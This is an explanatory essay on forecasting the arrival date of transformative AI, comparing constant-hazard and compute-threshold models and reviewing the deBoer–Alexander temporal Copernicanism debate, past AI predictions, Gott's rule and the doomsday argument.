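# Is the arrival date of transformative AI predictable from trends, or a matter of chance?

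## What it would mean for the date to be predictable

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI has done so yet, and forecasters disagree about whether the date can be predicted as well as about the date itself. Some think that growth in computing power and research effort roughly determines when TAI will arrive, so anyone who follows those trends closely can predict at least the decade. Others think that the trends can't be used to predict a date, or that any one generation has only a tiny chance of living through an event of that size. The field of AI dates back to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and after seventy years researchers still have not established how long TAI will take to develop.

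Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because forecasters put dates on different events.

### What the forecasts are about

The term TAI comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His test was consequences, and likeness to a human mind did not matter. Since "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgment, he added three more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably do:

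- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition.
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), another Open Philanthropy report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its abilities, as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI would very likely be transformative, but Karnofsky allowed for TAI without AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress enough to count as TAI, even if it failed at much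 of what an ordinary office worker does.

AI's effects also lag behind its abilities. When Open Philanthropy wrote of impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within decades, it meant that AI developments might by then have "locked in" the impact, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. A survey of economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters suggests that the gap could be wide. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts with the independence of a chief executive. Many people would call that AGI. Yet Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that the fastest scenarios would lift economic growth only to levels not seen since the Second World War,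 well short of the 30% a year that some economic studies of AI call explosive.

Small changes in wording also matter. The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish in AI. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation of labor by 2098, although one would expect the two dates to be close. The survey's authors say they do not know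 why the gap is so large. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used nearly the same name as "high-level machine intelligence" for a lower bar, the point when machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Other targets are less demanding still. The forecasting site Metaculus takes predictions on "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a short, fixed list of tests. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours last revised in October 2026, cites forecasts by a group called the AI Futures Project. The group expects an "automated coder" around 2027–2030 and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026,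 in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it.

So a forecaster who predicts an automated coder in 2028 may not disagree with one who predicts the automation of every occupation in 2098, because they are predicting different events.

### A constant chance each year

Suppose now that the target is fixed, and that TAI depends on some discovery that is exactly as likely to come in one year as in any other. The chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet, is its hazard rate. Here the hazard rate is constant, as it is for someone who buys one ticket in the same lottery every year. If the rate is *h*, the probability of getting through *n* years without TAI is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the probability that TAI arrives within those *n* years is

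1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If TAI has a 1% chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance that it arrives within ten years is under 10%. Over 70 years, about a lifetime, the chance that it doesn't arrive is 0.99^70, or about 0.495, so the chance that it does is about 50%.

| Hazard rate per year | Arrival within 10 years | Arrival within 70 years | Years until arrival is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
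| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.4% | about 3,500 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | about 690 |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 69 |
| 3% | 26% | 88% | 23 |

If the arrival date of transformative AI is a matter of chance, it doesn't follow that arrival is unlikely in our time, though people often argue as if it did. The likelihood depends on the size of the hazard, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already.

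Chance rules out a precise forecast. Even someone who knew that the hazard was 1% a year could say only that TAI has an 80% probability of arriving between about 10 and about 230 years from now. Waiting would not narrow this range, because after 70 years without TAI, the probability of arrival in the next 70 years would still be about 50%.

### A driver that climbs to an unknown level

If the date is predictable from trends, TAI arrives when some input to AI research that grows year by year reaches the level TAI requires. The usual candidate for this input, or driver, is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By 80,000 Hours' figures, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since the deep learning era began, or roughly tenfold every 20 months.

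If TAI needed a thousand times the present training compute, growth at that pace would get there in five years. A million times as much would take ten years, so even a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement would shift the date by only five years. This is why trend forecasters are confident, but their argument depends on the growth continuing. 80,000 Hours thinks that limits on chip production could cut the growth of available computing power to about 50% a year from around 2029, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take 17 years.

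Under a constant hazard, TAI would be as likely to arrive next year as before even if the world's computing power and research staff stopped growing tomorrow. On the threshold picture, it would then never arrive, unless they had already reached the required level. 80,000 Hours makes a milder version of this point in arguing against treating each coming five-year period as about equally likely to bring AGI. It argues that if compute and research labour bring AGI about, it is most likely to arrive while they are growing fastest.

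If the date depends on a driver reaching a required level, someone who knew that level and the driver's future path would know the year. Under a constant hazard, even someone who knew the rate would face a spread of two centuries, with nothing further to learn that could narrow it. The date is therefore predictable to the extent that the present uncertainty comes from ignorance that study could reduce.

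Hardly anyone holds either picture in its pure form. Davidson calls the assumption of a constant chance per attempt unrealistic, but keeps it because his method deliberately sets aside the details of AI research. The simplest version of the method counts each calendar year as an attempt, while some versions count a given percentage increase in compute, so faster growth means more attempts per year. A threshold forecaster who does not know the required level has to spread probability over many years, which produces a hazard rate that rises and falls with the driver's growth. Such a forecast can look just like a lottery with changing odds. Davidson says explicitly that his own probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

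### Where the uncertainty comes from

A threshold forecast can be wrong because of errors in the estimated threshold or the driver's projected path, or because of human decisions and accidents in the meantime.

The level is the hardest to check in advance. One old approach set it at the processing power of a human brain and asked when affordable computers would match that. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that, on some definitions, they might already have done so, but no transformation followed. Either the estimates put the level too low, or AI lacked something other than raw processing power. Karnofsky gave such comparisons very little weight in forecasting what AI could do.

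A threshold model built by Epoch AI, a research institute, illustrates how the predicted date depends on the driver's path. The model's inputs include the growth of spending on training, and *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares its output under three sets of assumptions. With Epoch's own inputs, in which spending grows by 34% to 91% a year, the median date for TAI is 2036. With inputs from the experts in a forecasting tournament, who expected growth of roughly 6% to 20%, the median is 2052. With inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, who expected 6% to 11%, it is 2065. Other inputs also varied, so spending does not account for the whole difference, but it matters a great deal because growth compounds. At 60% a year spending rises tenfold in five years, while at 8% that takes thirty. 80,000 Hours cites growth of about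 2.5-fold a year for recent years, which is faster than any of the three ranges, so all three groups expected growth to slow.

The date also depends on decisions and accidents. A war over Taiwan would probably destroy most of the factories that make the leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours quotes a Metaculus estimate from February 2025 that put the probability of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. A recession or a regulatory crackdown could also delay transformative AI by years, while a conflict with China might speed it up by setting off a rush of investment. Events like these are much closer to chance than to a trend, and forecasters often leave them out, so a sound forecast can still miss the date. The 2023 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* are conditional on science continuing undisrupted, and 80,000 Hours gives its probabilities "absent a major pause".

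### Starting points

A forecaster needs a starting probability, called a prior, which evidence from chips or benchmarks then raises or lowers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who believes her startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and almost none become like Google, so her claim starts out very improbable and she has to show what makes her company different. Startups in general are the reference class, the group in which the forecaster places her company, and the fraction of them that succeed is the base rate.

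For TAI, the estimated probability depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Karnofsky's 2016 post counts two transitions of the right size in about 10,000 years. He mentions them to show that such transitions happen, but they also imply a rate of 0.02% a year, or 1.4% over a 70-year life. If the count starts only 300 years ago, a window chosen to include the industrial revolution, one event in 300 years gives a lifetime chance of about 21%. Davidson gives an example, with invented numbers, in which technologies that automate as much as AGI would arrive less than once a century. This caps the yearly chance at 1% and the lifetime chance at about 50%. In the same example he also treats AGI as a hard computer science problem, and supposes that researchers solve a quarter of those within 20 years. All of these are defensible descriptions of TAI or AGI, and arithmetic cannot determine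 which is right, so Davidson uses several classes and weights them by judgment.

### When it comes, and how surprised to be

People who argue about trends are often asking when TAI will come, while people who argue about priors are often asking how surprised a given generation should be if it comes in their lifetime.

The date of an event can be predictable even if people should be surprised to live through it, and the reverse is also possible. A total solar eclipse passes over any particular town only once every few centuries on average, so a random resident should be surprised to see one from home, but astronomers can predict the time of the next one to the second. If an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, nobody can predict the year, but no generation should be astonished to see it.

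The "temporal Copernican principle", the assumption that one's own time is nothing special, makes it surprising for transformative AI to arrive in our time, and so gives that date a low prior. The growth of training compute is evidence about the date, and strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Karnofsky gives the sceptic's calculation for the related claim that this is the most important century. If humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He thinks there are good reasons to start near 1 in 1,000, and he puts the probability for this century at 15% to 30%. To get there from 1 in 1,000, he needs evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From 1 in 100,000, he would need evidence about a hundred times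 stronger.

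## DeBoer and Alexander on the odds of living through an upheaval

The American essayist Freddie deBoer makes a blunt version of the sceptic's calculation in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). He is arguing against the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a long list of others who, in his view, overrate the importance of their own time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. DeBoer assumes they will last another 50,000, for a total of 300,000, and that Harari will live to 100. He then asks how likely it is that this one life overlaps with the most important period in human history.

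He says Harari's lifetime makes up 0.33% of human existence, but 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%. The error makes his case look ten times weaker than his own premises make it.

DeBoer's temporal Copernican principle is that commentators, especially those writing about AI, should assume that they do not live at a particularly important time, and should require extraordinary evidence for any claim that they do. He grants that special times can happen, but he thinks that people in 25, 50 or 500 years will almost certainly not look back on the 2020s as a turning point.

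Two of his supporting points are stronger than the arithmetic. One is that people tend to overrate the importance of their own time because it is the only one they experience. A forecaster who feels that the present is momentous should discount that feeling, since people in quiet centuries presumably had it too.

The other is that growth slowed about fifty years ago. DeBoer argues that the inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight, changed lives far more than the iPhone has. The economist J. Bradford De Long's figures also show a slowdown. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, estimates that world output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and a little over 3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, excluding his allowance for new kinds of goods. But the later rate was still nearly three times that of the nineteenth century,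 when railways spread and output grew by a little over 1% a year on the same basis.

### What is wrong with counting years

The 0.033% is the chance that a single moment, placed at random in 300,000 years, falls within a given century. DeBoer also asks a broader question, which is whether a life overlaps with any particularly important period. That is more likely the more such periods there are and the longer they last. For a life of *L* years, a period of *P* years and a history of *T* years, the chance of an overlap is about (*L* + *P*)/*T*. If the spread of farming took 3,000 years, a 100-year life placed at random had about a 1% chance of overlapping with it.

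The bigger problem is the assumption that every century is equally likely to contain an upheaval. Astronomers had encountered a version of this problem before deBoer wrote. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) argue that it makes sense to speak of a typical place in the universe, because on large scales the universe is much the same everywhere and one can take an average, but not of a typical time, because the universe keeps changing. For instance, the share of a galaxy's ordinary matter that is gas falls from 100% towards zero, so its average depends on how far ahead one looks. They add that rejecting the idea of a typical time does not justify "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own times matter most.

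Human history has changed at least as much. By De Long's figures, the world's population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 6 billion in 2000, and a century with 4 million people has far fewer chances for an invention or a man-made disaster than one with 6 billion.

### Births and growth

The blogger Scott Alexander, who was on deBoer's list, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He argues that the right measure depends on the kind of event. He accepts deBoer's reasoning for asteroids, because an asteroid is as likely to hit in one century as in another. Someone who lives 100 years has about a 0.03% chance of seeing the largest strike in 300,000 years.

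Other events depend on how many people there are. The greatest playwright in history, for example, is more likely to come from a century with many people than from one with few. DeBoer himself, correcting the myth that the living outnumber the dead, says that about 7% of all humans who have ever existed are alive now. That is some two hundred times the calendar share. Alexander adds that by the time a person dies, about 10% of all humans will have been alive at some point during that person's life.

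Inventions depend on how fast technology and the economy are advancing, and Alexander thinks nuclear weapons, global warming and the "singularity", a common name for runaway technological change, do too. He first measures progress by world output, which he puts at about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and about $120 trillion now, adjusted for inflation. By that measure, 66% of all economic progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

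Absolute growth flatters the present, though, because a gain of a hundred bushels of corn counts the same whether the farmer started with 10 or with 10,000. A logarithmic scale gives equal weight to equal percentage gains. If output was *Y*₀ when the count starts, *Y*₁ at deBoer's birth and *Y*₂ now, then his lifetime's share is

ln(*Y*₂/*Y*₁) / ln(*Y*₂/*Y*₀),

which Alexander puts at about 20%.

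To address the point about slower growth, Alexander repeats the calculation with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists who believe in a slowdown usually cite this measure. Reading the values off a paper by eye, he estimates that 35% of the absolute increase and 15% of the logarithmic increase fall within deBoer's lifetime. So even on the measure most favourable to deBoer's argument, his lifetime's share of the increase is far larger than its share of the years.

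Some readers rejected this kind of estimate altogether. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted the physicist Sean Carroll, who asks why anyone should count humans, when counting all living creatures or only people in technologically advanced societies would give wildly different answers. Carroll would allow this reasoning for a population in equilibrium, where each generation is much like the last, but modern humanity isn't in equilibrium. His objection applies to deBoer's counting of years at least as much as to Alexander's counting of births.

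As a sanity check, Alexander also offers two examples from deBoer's lifetime. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in the Petrov incident of 1983, when a Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and he calls the present warming the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years. Alexander jokes about these "three-in-a-thousand coincidences", repeating deBoer's wrong figure, which should be three in ten thousand.

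The examples do look hand-picked. Alexander says in his footnotes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have been worse than the Petrov incident, and that a climate change about 130,000 years ago was larger, though it took several thousand years. He admits that he may be cheating by not defining "biggest climate shock". Both cases also result from industrial technology, so they are closer to one coincidence than two. They still show that man-made dangers cluster in the industrial era, which is enough to rule out the calendar measure for that class of event. But neither has yet become an upheaval, so they can't be used to estimate how often such dangers do.

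### From 15% to 30%

From these shares Alexander takes 15% as his best guess for the chance that the most exciting single advance in history so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He then borrows a definition from the economist Robin Hanson, for whom a singularity is a change in the economy as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is close to the definition of TAI, except that AI need not be the cause. Changes of that size have happened twice, so Alexander doubles 15% and gets about 30% for a change of that size within a lifetime. As a check, he notes that the industrial revolution was three or four lifetimes ago. (For the end of humanity he suggests perhaps 7%, and leaves the proper calculation, a form of the doomsday argument, undone.)

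Strictly, 0.3 is the expected number of upheavals in a lifetime rather than a probability, since the same calculation with seven past revolutions instead of two would give 105%. If upheavals occur independently and at a steady rate per unit of growth, the number in a lifetime follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. This correction is small compared with the two- or threefold error that Alexander says could come from how one defines a lifetime.

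The date at which the count starts matters more, and Alexander does not give one for his 20%. De Long's estimates make it possible to try several start dates. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book, identifies De Long's series and Angus Maddison's as the only long-run estimates of world growth that come close to best practice. The table triples De Long's output for 1980 to match Alexander's figures and shows the share of all logarithmic growth that has come since 1980. De Long's preferred series includes a fourfold allowance, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, for goods that did not exist in 1800, so the table also gives the shares without it.

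| Start of the count | Share since 1980, preferred series | Share since 1980, no allowance for new goods | Revolutions within the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 9% | 10% | Agricultural and industrial |
| AD 1 | 14% | 16% | Industrial |
| 1800 | 19% | 24% | Part of the industrial |

To get 20%, the count has to start between about 1550 and 1820, depending on the series, which leaves out the agricultural revolution, one of the two events in Alexander's calculation. Even his more cautious 15% matches a start around AD 1, thousands of years after farming began. A count that includes both revolutions has to go back to about 10,000 BC, where the share is 9% or 10%. Doubling that share gives about 0.2 expected upheavals and a 17% to 19% chance of at least one.

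That share is well below 30% but more than five hundred times deBoer's 0.033%. Going back further makes little difference, because the share is still 8% or 9% even starting from 300,000 BC.

For the years before 1820, De Long infers income per person from the speed of population growth, assuming that populations grew faster when people lived further above subsistence. He also warns that the agreement among estimates of early population doesn't make them correct. The main alternative, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), joins World Bank data from 1990 onwards to growth rates from two versions of Maddison's data, but it starts in AD 1, too late to include the start of farming. Using logarithms makes the share less sensitive to errors in the early figures. If output in 10,000 BC was ten times De Long's estimate, the share would rise only from 9% to 11%.

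### Whether past growth is a guide

All of these shares describe past growth, in a lifetime that has not so far included a third revolution, but a forecaster needs the chance for the years ahead. On De Long's preferred series, extended to the present in the same way, world output has grown about 150,000-fold since 10,000 BC, with two revolutions in that time, or roughly one for every 400-fold increase. If the economy grows by 3% a year for the next 40 years, it will slightly more than triple, and the chance of an upheaval is about 18%. At 2% a year the chance is about 12%, and with no growth it is zero.

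The 18% estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two events. Given two past revolutions, the 95% interval for the true average number of revolutions over the same stretch of growth runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. That widens the 18% to a range of 2% to 51%.

It is also unclear whether growth causes revolutions. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the growth since 10,000 BC in De Long's preferred series came after 1800, much of it because of the industrial revolution, so counting revolutions per unit of growth partly measures them against their own effects. Hanson once built a model in which the timing of past revolutions implies that another is due. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, describe how to test such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still hold. If industrialisation depended on a fluke,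 such as Protestantism, its date did not simply follow from what came before. They report that Hanson's model contradicts many plausible assumptions about how technology and society develop. Alexander uses only Hanson's definition, but his calculation still assumes that revolutions will keep coming at roughly the old rate.

Alexander thinks people should update the prior when they have further evidence. He writes that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but that anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. A reader of deBoer's made the same point about flying, where the tiny accident rate per departure is no comfort once a wing has come off. DeBoer's point about bias applies here, because people can sincerely believe they have such evidence and be wrong. The history of AI forecasting gives his point some support.

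### How earlier forecasts turned out

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People often cite Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, for this prediction, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. Machines were still far from this when the twenty years ran out, in 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser, who checked the original texts for Open Philanthropy, thinks Simon was claiming less than the quotation suggests, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

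Others put the date within their own lifetimes. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would cause an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky (died 2016), another founder of the field, was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

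Their colleagues were more cautious. Donald Michie reported a 1972 survey of computer scientists in which 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median estimate, fifty years, was longer than in almost any survey since. Those fifty years ended in 2022, so about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic.

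Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. By 2012, fifteen of those dates had passed without it. They found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, a theory that would have fit deBoer's suspicions. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 "expert" predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

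Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column they had read as marking experts actually recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree. When Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters, 54% of predictions by people working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

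AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, includes 18 people who made forecasts before 2000. Their median predicted date was 2024, so about half of those forecasts have now failed too, unless today's systems count as human-level AI.

### What the failures are worth

The success rate of dated forecasts has to be zero until human-level AI exists, because every forecast has either failed already or not yet come due. It would be zero whether AI were about to arrive or centuries away. The failures are also not independent. They all follow from the fact that human-level AI has not arrived in the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop, so a forecaster should count them as one piece of evidence.

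Someone who always gives even odds of AI within twenty years is assuming a hazard rate of about 3.4% a year. If that had been the true rate since 1956, the chance of seventy years without AI would have been about 9%, which is real evidence against the twenty-year forecast but far from a refutation. At 1% a year the chance would have been about 50%, so the long wait barely counts against that rate. A threshold forecaster can also reply that Simon's computers were nowhere near the required level, so his failure has little bearing on forecasts about much larger machines.

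Forecasters who always say "twenty years" are not necessarily acting in bad faith. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. For example, a forecaster who believed transformative AI had the same 3.4% chance of arriving each year should have given the same median wait, about twenty years, in 1960, 1990 and 2020.

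The same page describes a flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's argument that recent predictions resemble the failed ones and so probably share their errors. Short forecasts can be proved wrong sooner, so any collection of failures will contain too many of them. By 2012, for example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 could have failed, but a forty-year forecast made the same day could not have.

The sample is poor in other ways. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, many times the number Armstrong and Sotala had. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who predict exciting dates may also be more eager to publish them. AI Impacts found that people surveyed gave dates roughly a decade later than similar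 people gave in public statements.

In nearly every generation of the past 10,000 years, anyone who predicted epochal change of any kind within their own lifetime would have been wrong. Someone who always predicted against it would have had an excellent record, but would have been wrong about the lifetimes of people born in Britain in 1760.

The failures do show that standing in the field and confidence were not enough to get the date right. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation, which bears on whether the date is predictable at all, is that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", work that needs only labour and money, but bad at predicting insight. For example, nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. People who forecast that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain treated its development as pure grind, often without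 arguing that new ideas were unnecessary.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of his time in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus was largely right about their weaknesses, and for roughly the right reasons.

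## Gott's rule and the doomsday argument applied to the wait for AI

Someone who knew only that researchers have worked on AI for seventy years without producing TAI could still estimate the remaining wait. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott described a method for doing so in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). Gott and deBoer both rely on the temporal Copernican principle, but Gott applies it to how long something will last, while deBoer applies it to how important a period is.

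Gott thought of the method in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In a 1999 interview excerpted on the blog Farnam Street, he recalls reasoning that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. In that case, it had between two years and eight months left, if three quarters of its life had passed, and 24 years left, if only a quarter had. The Wall came down twenty years later, within that range.

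The general rule takes one more step. Suppose a phase has lasted *T* years so far, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in it. The fraction of the phase that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The phase will last at least *t* more years if that fraction is no larger than *T*/(*T* + *t*), so

P(at least *t* more years) = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

There is a 95% chance that the fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At the lower bound, the remaining time is 39 times the elapsed time, and at the upper bound it is 1/39 of the elapsed time. The 95% range for the remaining time therefore runs from *T*/39 to 39*T*.

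### Seventy years without TAI

If the phase is AI research without TAI, and it began at Dartmouth in 1956, then *T* is 70. The chance that the phase lasts at least ten more years is 70/80, or 87.5%, which leaves a 12.5% chance of TAI within ten years. The chance within thirty years is 30%, and the median wait is another seventy years, which puts TAI in 2096. The 95% range runs from about 1.8 years to 2,730 years. (Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula for the chance that an unbroken run continues, gives nearly the same figures.)

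The rule implies a hazard rate of 1/*T*, which is now about 1.4% a year. Unlike the lottery with a constant chance, this hazard falls as the wait grows. It was 10% a year in 1966 and 2.5% in 1996. Applied in 1966, the rule gave even odds of TAI by 1976, and applied in 1976, it gave even odds by 1996. TAI did not arrive by either date, though under the rule half of such bets should fail. The forecast from 1996, of even odds by 2036, is still open.

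Gott has checked the method on cases where the outcome came sooner. On the day his paper appeared, he telephoned the theatres running all 44 plays and musicals listed in the *New Yorker*. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that 40 had since closed, all within their 95% ranges. He also looked up the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day he made the calls. Assuming that no leader stays in office past the age of 100, 312 of these cases were settled by 2003, and the ranges were right in 295 of them, or 94.6%.

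These successes are less impressive than they look, because the top of the range is 1,521 times the bottom. For the musical *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, the range went from 100 days to 415 years. The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment* (2000), pointed out that anyone could have claimed the same success with a similarly wide range. He thought it would be fairer to test the rule on the high probability it gives to very long survival. For example, the rule gave Gott, who was 46 in 1993, a one in three chance of living past 139.

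### What changes once the age is known

Caves (2008) raises a deeper objection in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*. He agrees that if someone comes across a phase without knowing when it began, there is an even chance that less than half of it has passed. But this is almost useless as a forecast because it gives no number of years. Gott gets his numbers by using the phase's known age, and once the age is known, the present is no longer a random point among all the possible ones.

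What a forecaster should do instead, Caves argues, is start with a prior for the total length of the phase, cross out the lengths that the observed age rules out, and rescale the rest. If *S*(*x*) is the prior probability that the phase lasts at least *x* years, then

P(at least *t* more years, given age *T*) = *S*(*T* + *t*)/*S*(*T*).

This formula no longer depends on the Copernican principle. It agrees with Gott's only if *S*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*, which means that something of any age has an even chance of reaching twice that age.

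Gott's rule implies that a dog of any age has an even chance of living to twice that age, which few people believe. In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, though by his own rule he stood to gain $3,000 on average. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition and that the rule should apply to a dog chosen at random. Caves took this as a concession, because Gott's published forecasts are about particular things whose ages he knows.

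Gott's rule did well on Broadway because the running times of long-running shows fit it closely. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the cosmologist Ken Olum (2000) looked at the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Past a peak at 50 to 100 days, the number of shows falls with length in almost exactly the way the rule requires. The fit is poor for new shows. By Gott's rule, a show that has been open for four days should have a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156 days, but in Olum's data the chance was 78%. Nobody has a list of past waits for TAI on which to check the rule in the same way.

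In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland still defend the core of Gott's idea. They imagine a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. Clocks show that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. Most people would expect the second to go on for longer, and would be surprised to see it stop just as they arrived. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks the visitor should make no forecast without data on geysers, since for all the visitor knows, almost every geyser erupts for slightly more than ten years. Monton and Kierland think it is hard to keep to that in practice. They seem right at least that a person with no idea of the timescale needs some prior, and that one favouring no timescale is a natural choice. Caves agrees that the rule is the best bet in that situation, but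 thinks the situation is rare.

### Counting births

Alexander guessed that the chance of humanity's end was perhaps 7%, but did not calculate it. Gott's rule can supply a figure once we decide what to count. Gott counted years. With 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* behind us, the chance of an end within the next 80 years is 0.04%. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) explains why the argument should count births instead. A random human is equally likely to hold any place in the order of birth, but is more likely to live when the population is larger, and the population has grown.

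The demographers Kaneda and Haub (2021), in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, estimate that about 117 billion people have been born since 190,000 BC. At 130 million births a year, the next 80 years will add 10.4 billion. The chance that the series of births ends before then is

10.4 / (117 + 10.4) ≈ 8%,

which is close to Alexander's guess and about two hundred times the figure from counting years. The 95% range for births still to come runs from 3 billion to 4.6 trillion, or from 23 to 35,000 years at the present rate.

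The estimate of past births is uncertain. Kaneda and Haub call it "part science and part art" because no population records exist for more than 99% of the human past, and *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce their method. Bostrom used 60 billion, which raises the 8% to 15%, a small change compared with the effect of counting births instead of years.

### The doomsday argument

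Bostrom thinks Gott's version fails because it doesn't account for what people already know about the risks to humanity. He prefers another version, which the physicist Brandon Carter thought of first and the philosopher John Leslie published in 1989. It starts from a person's prior and adjusts it.

Suppose there are only two possibilities: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion. After considering wars, asteroids and the rest, someone gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. This person then takes into account being roughly the 60 billionth human. If each place in the order of birth is equally likely, the chance of having that particular place is one in 200 billion on the first theory and one in 200 trillion on the second, a thousand times less. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the 5% into

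0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98%.

The same reasoning is uncontroversial for urns. If one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and a ball drawn at random from one of them is number 7, it almost certainly came from the small urn. The controversial step is treating oneself as the ball. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which holds that observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers in their reference class.

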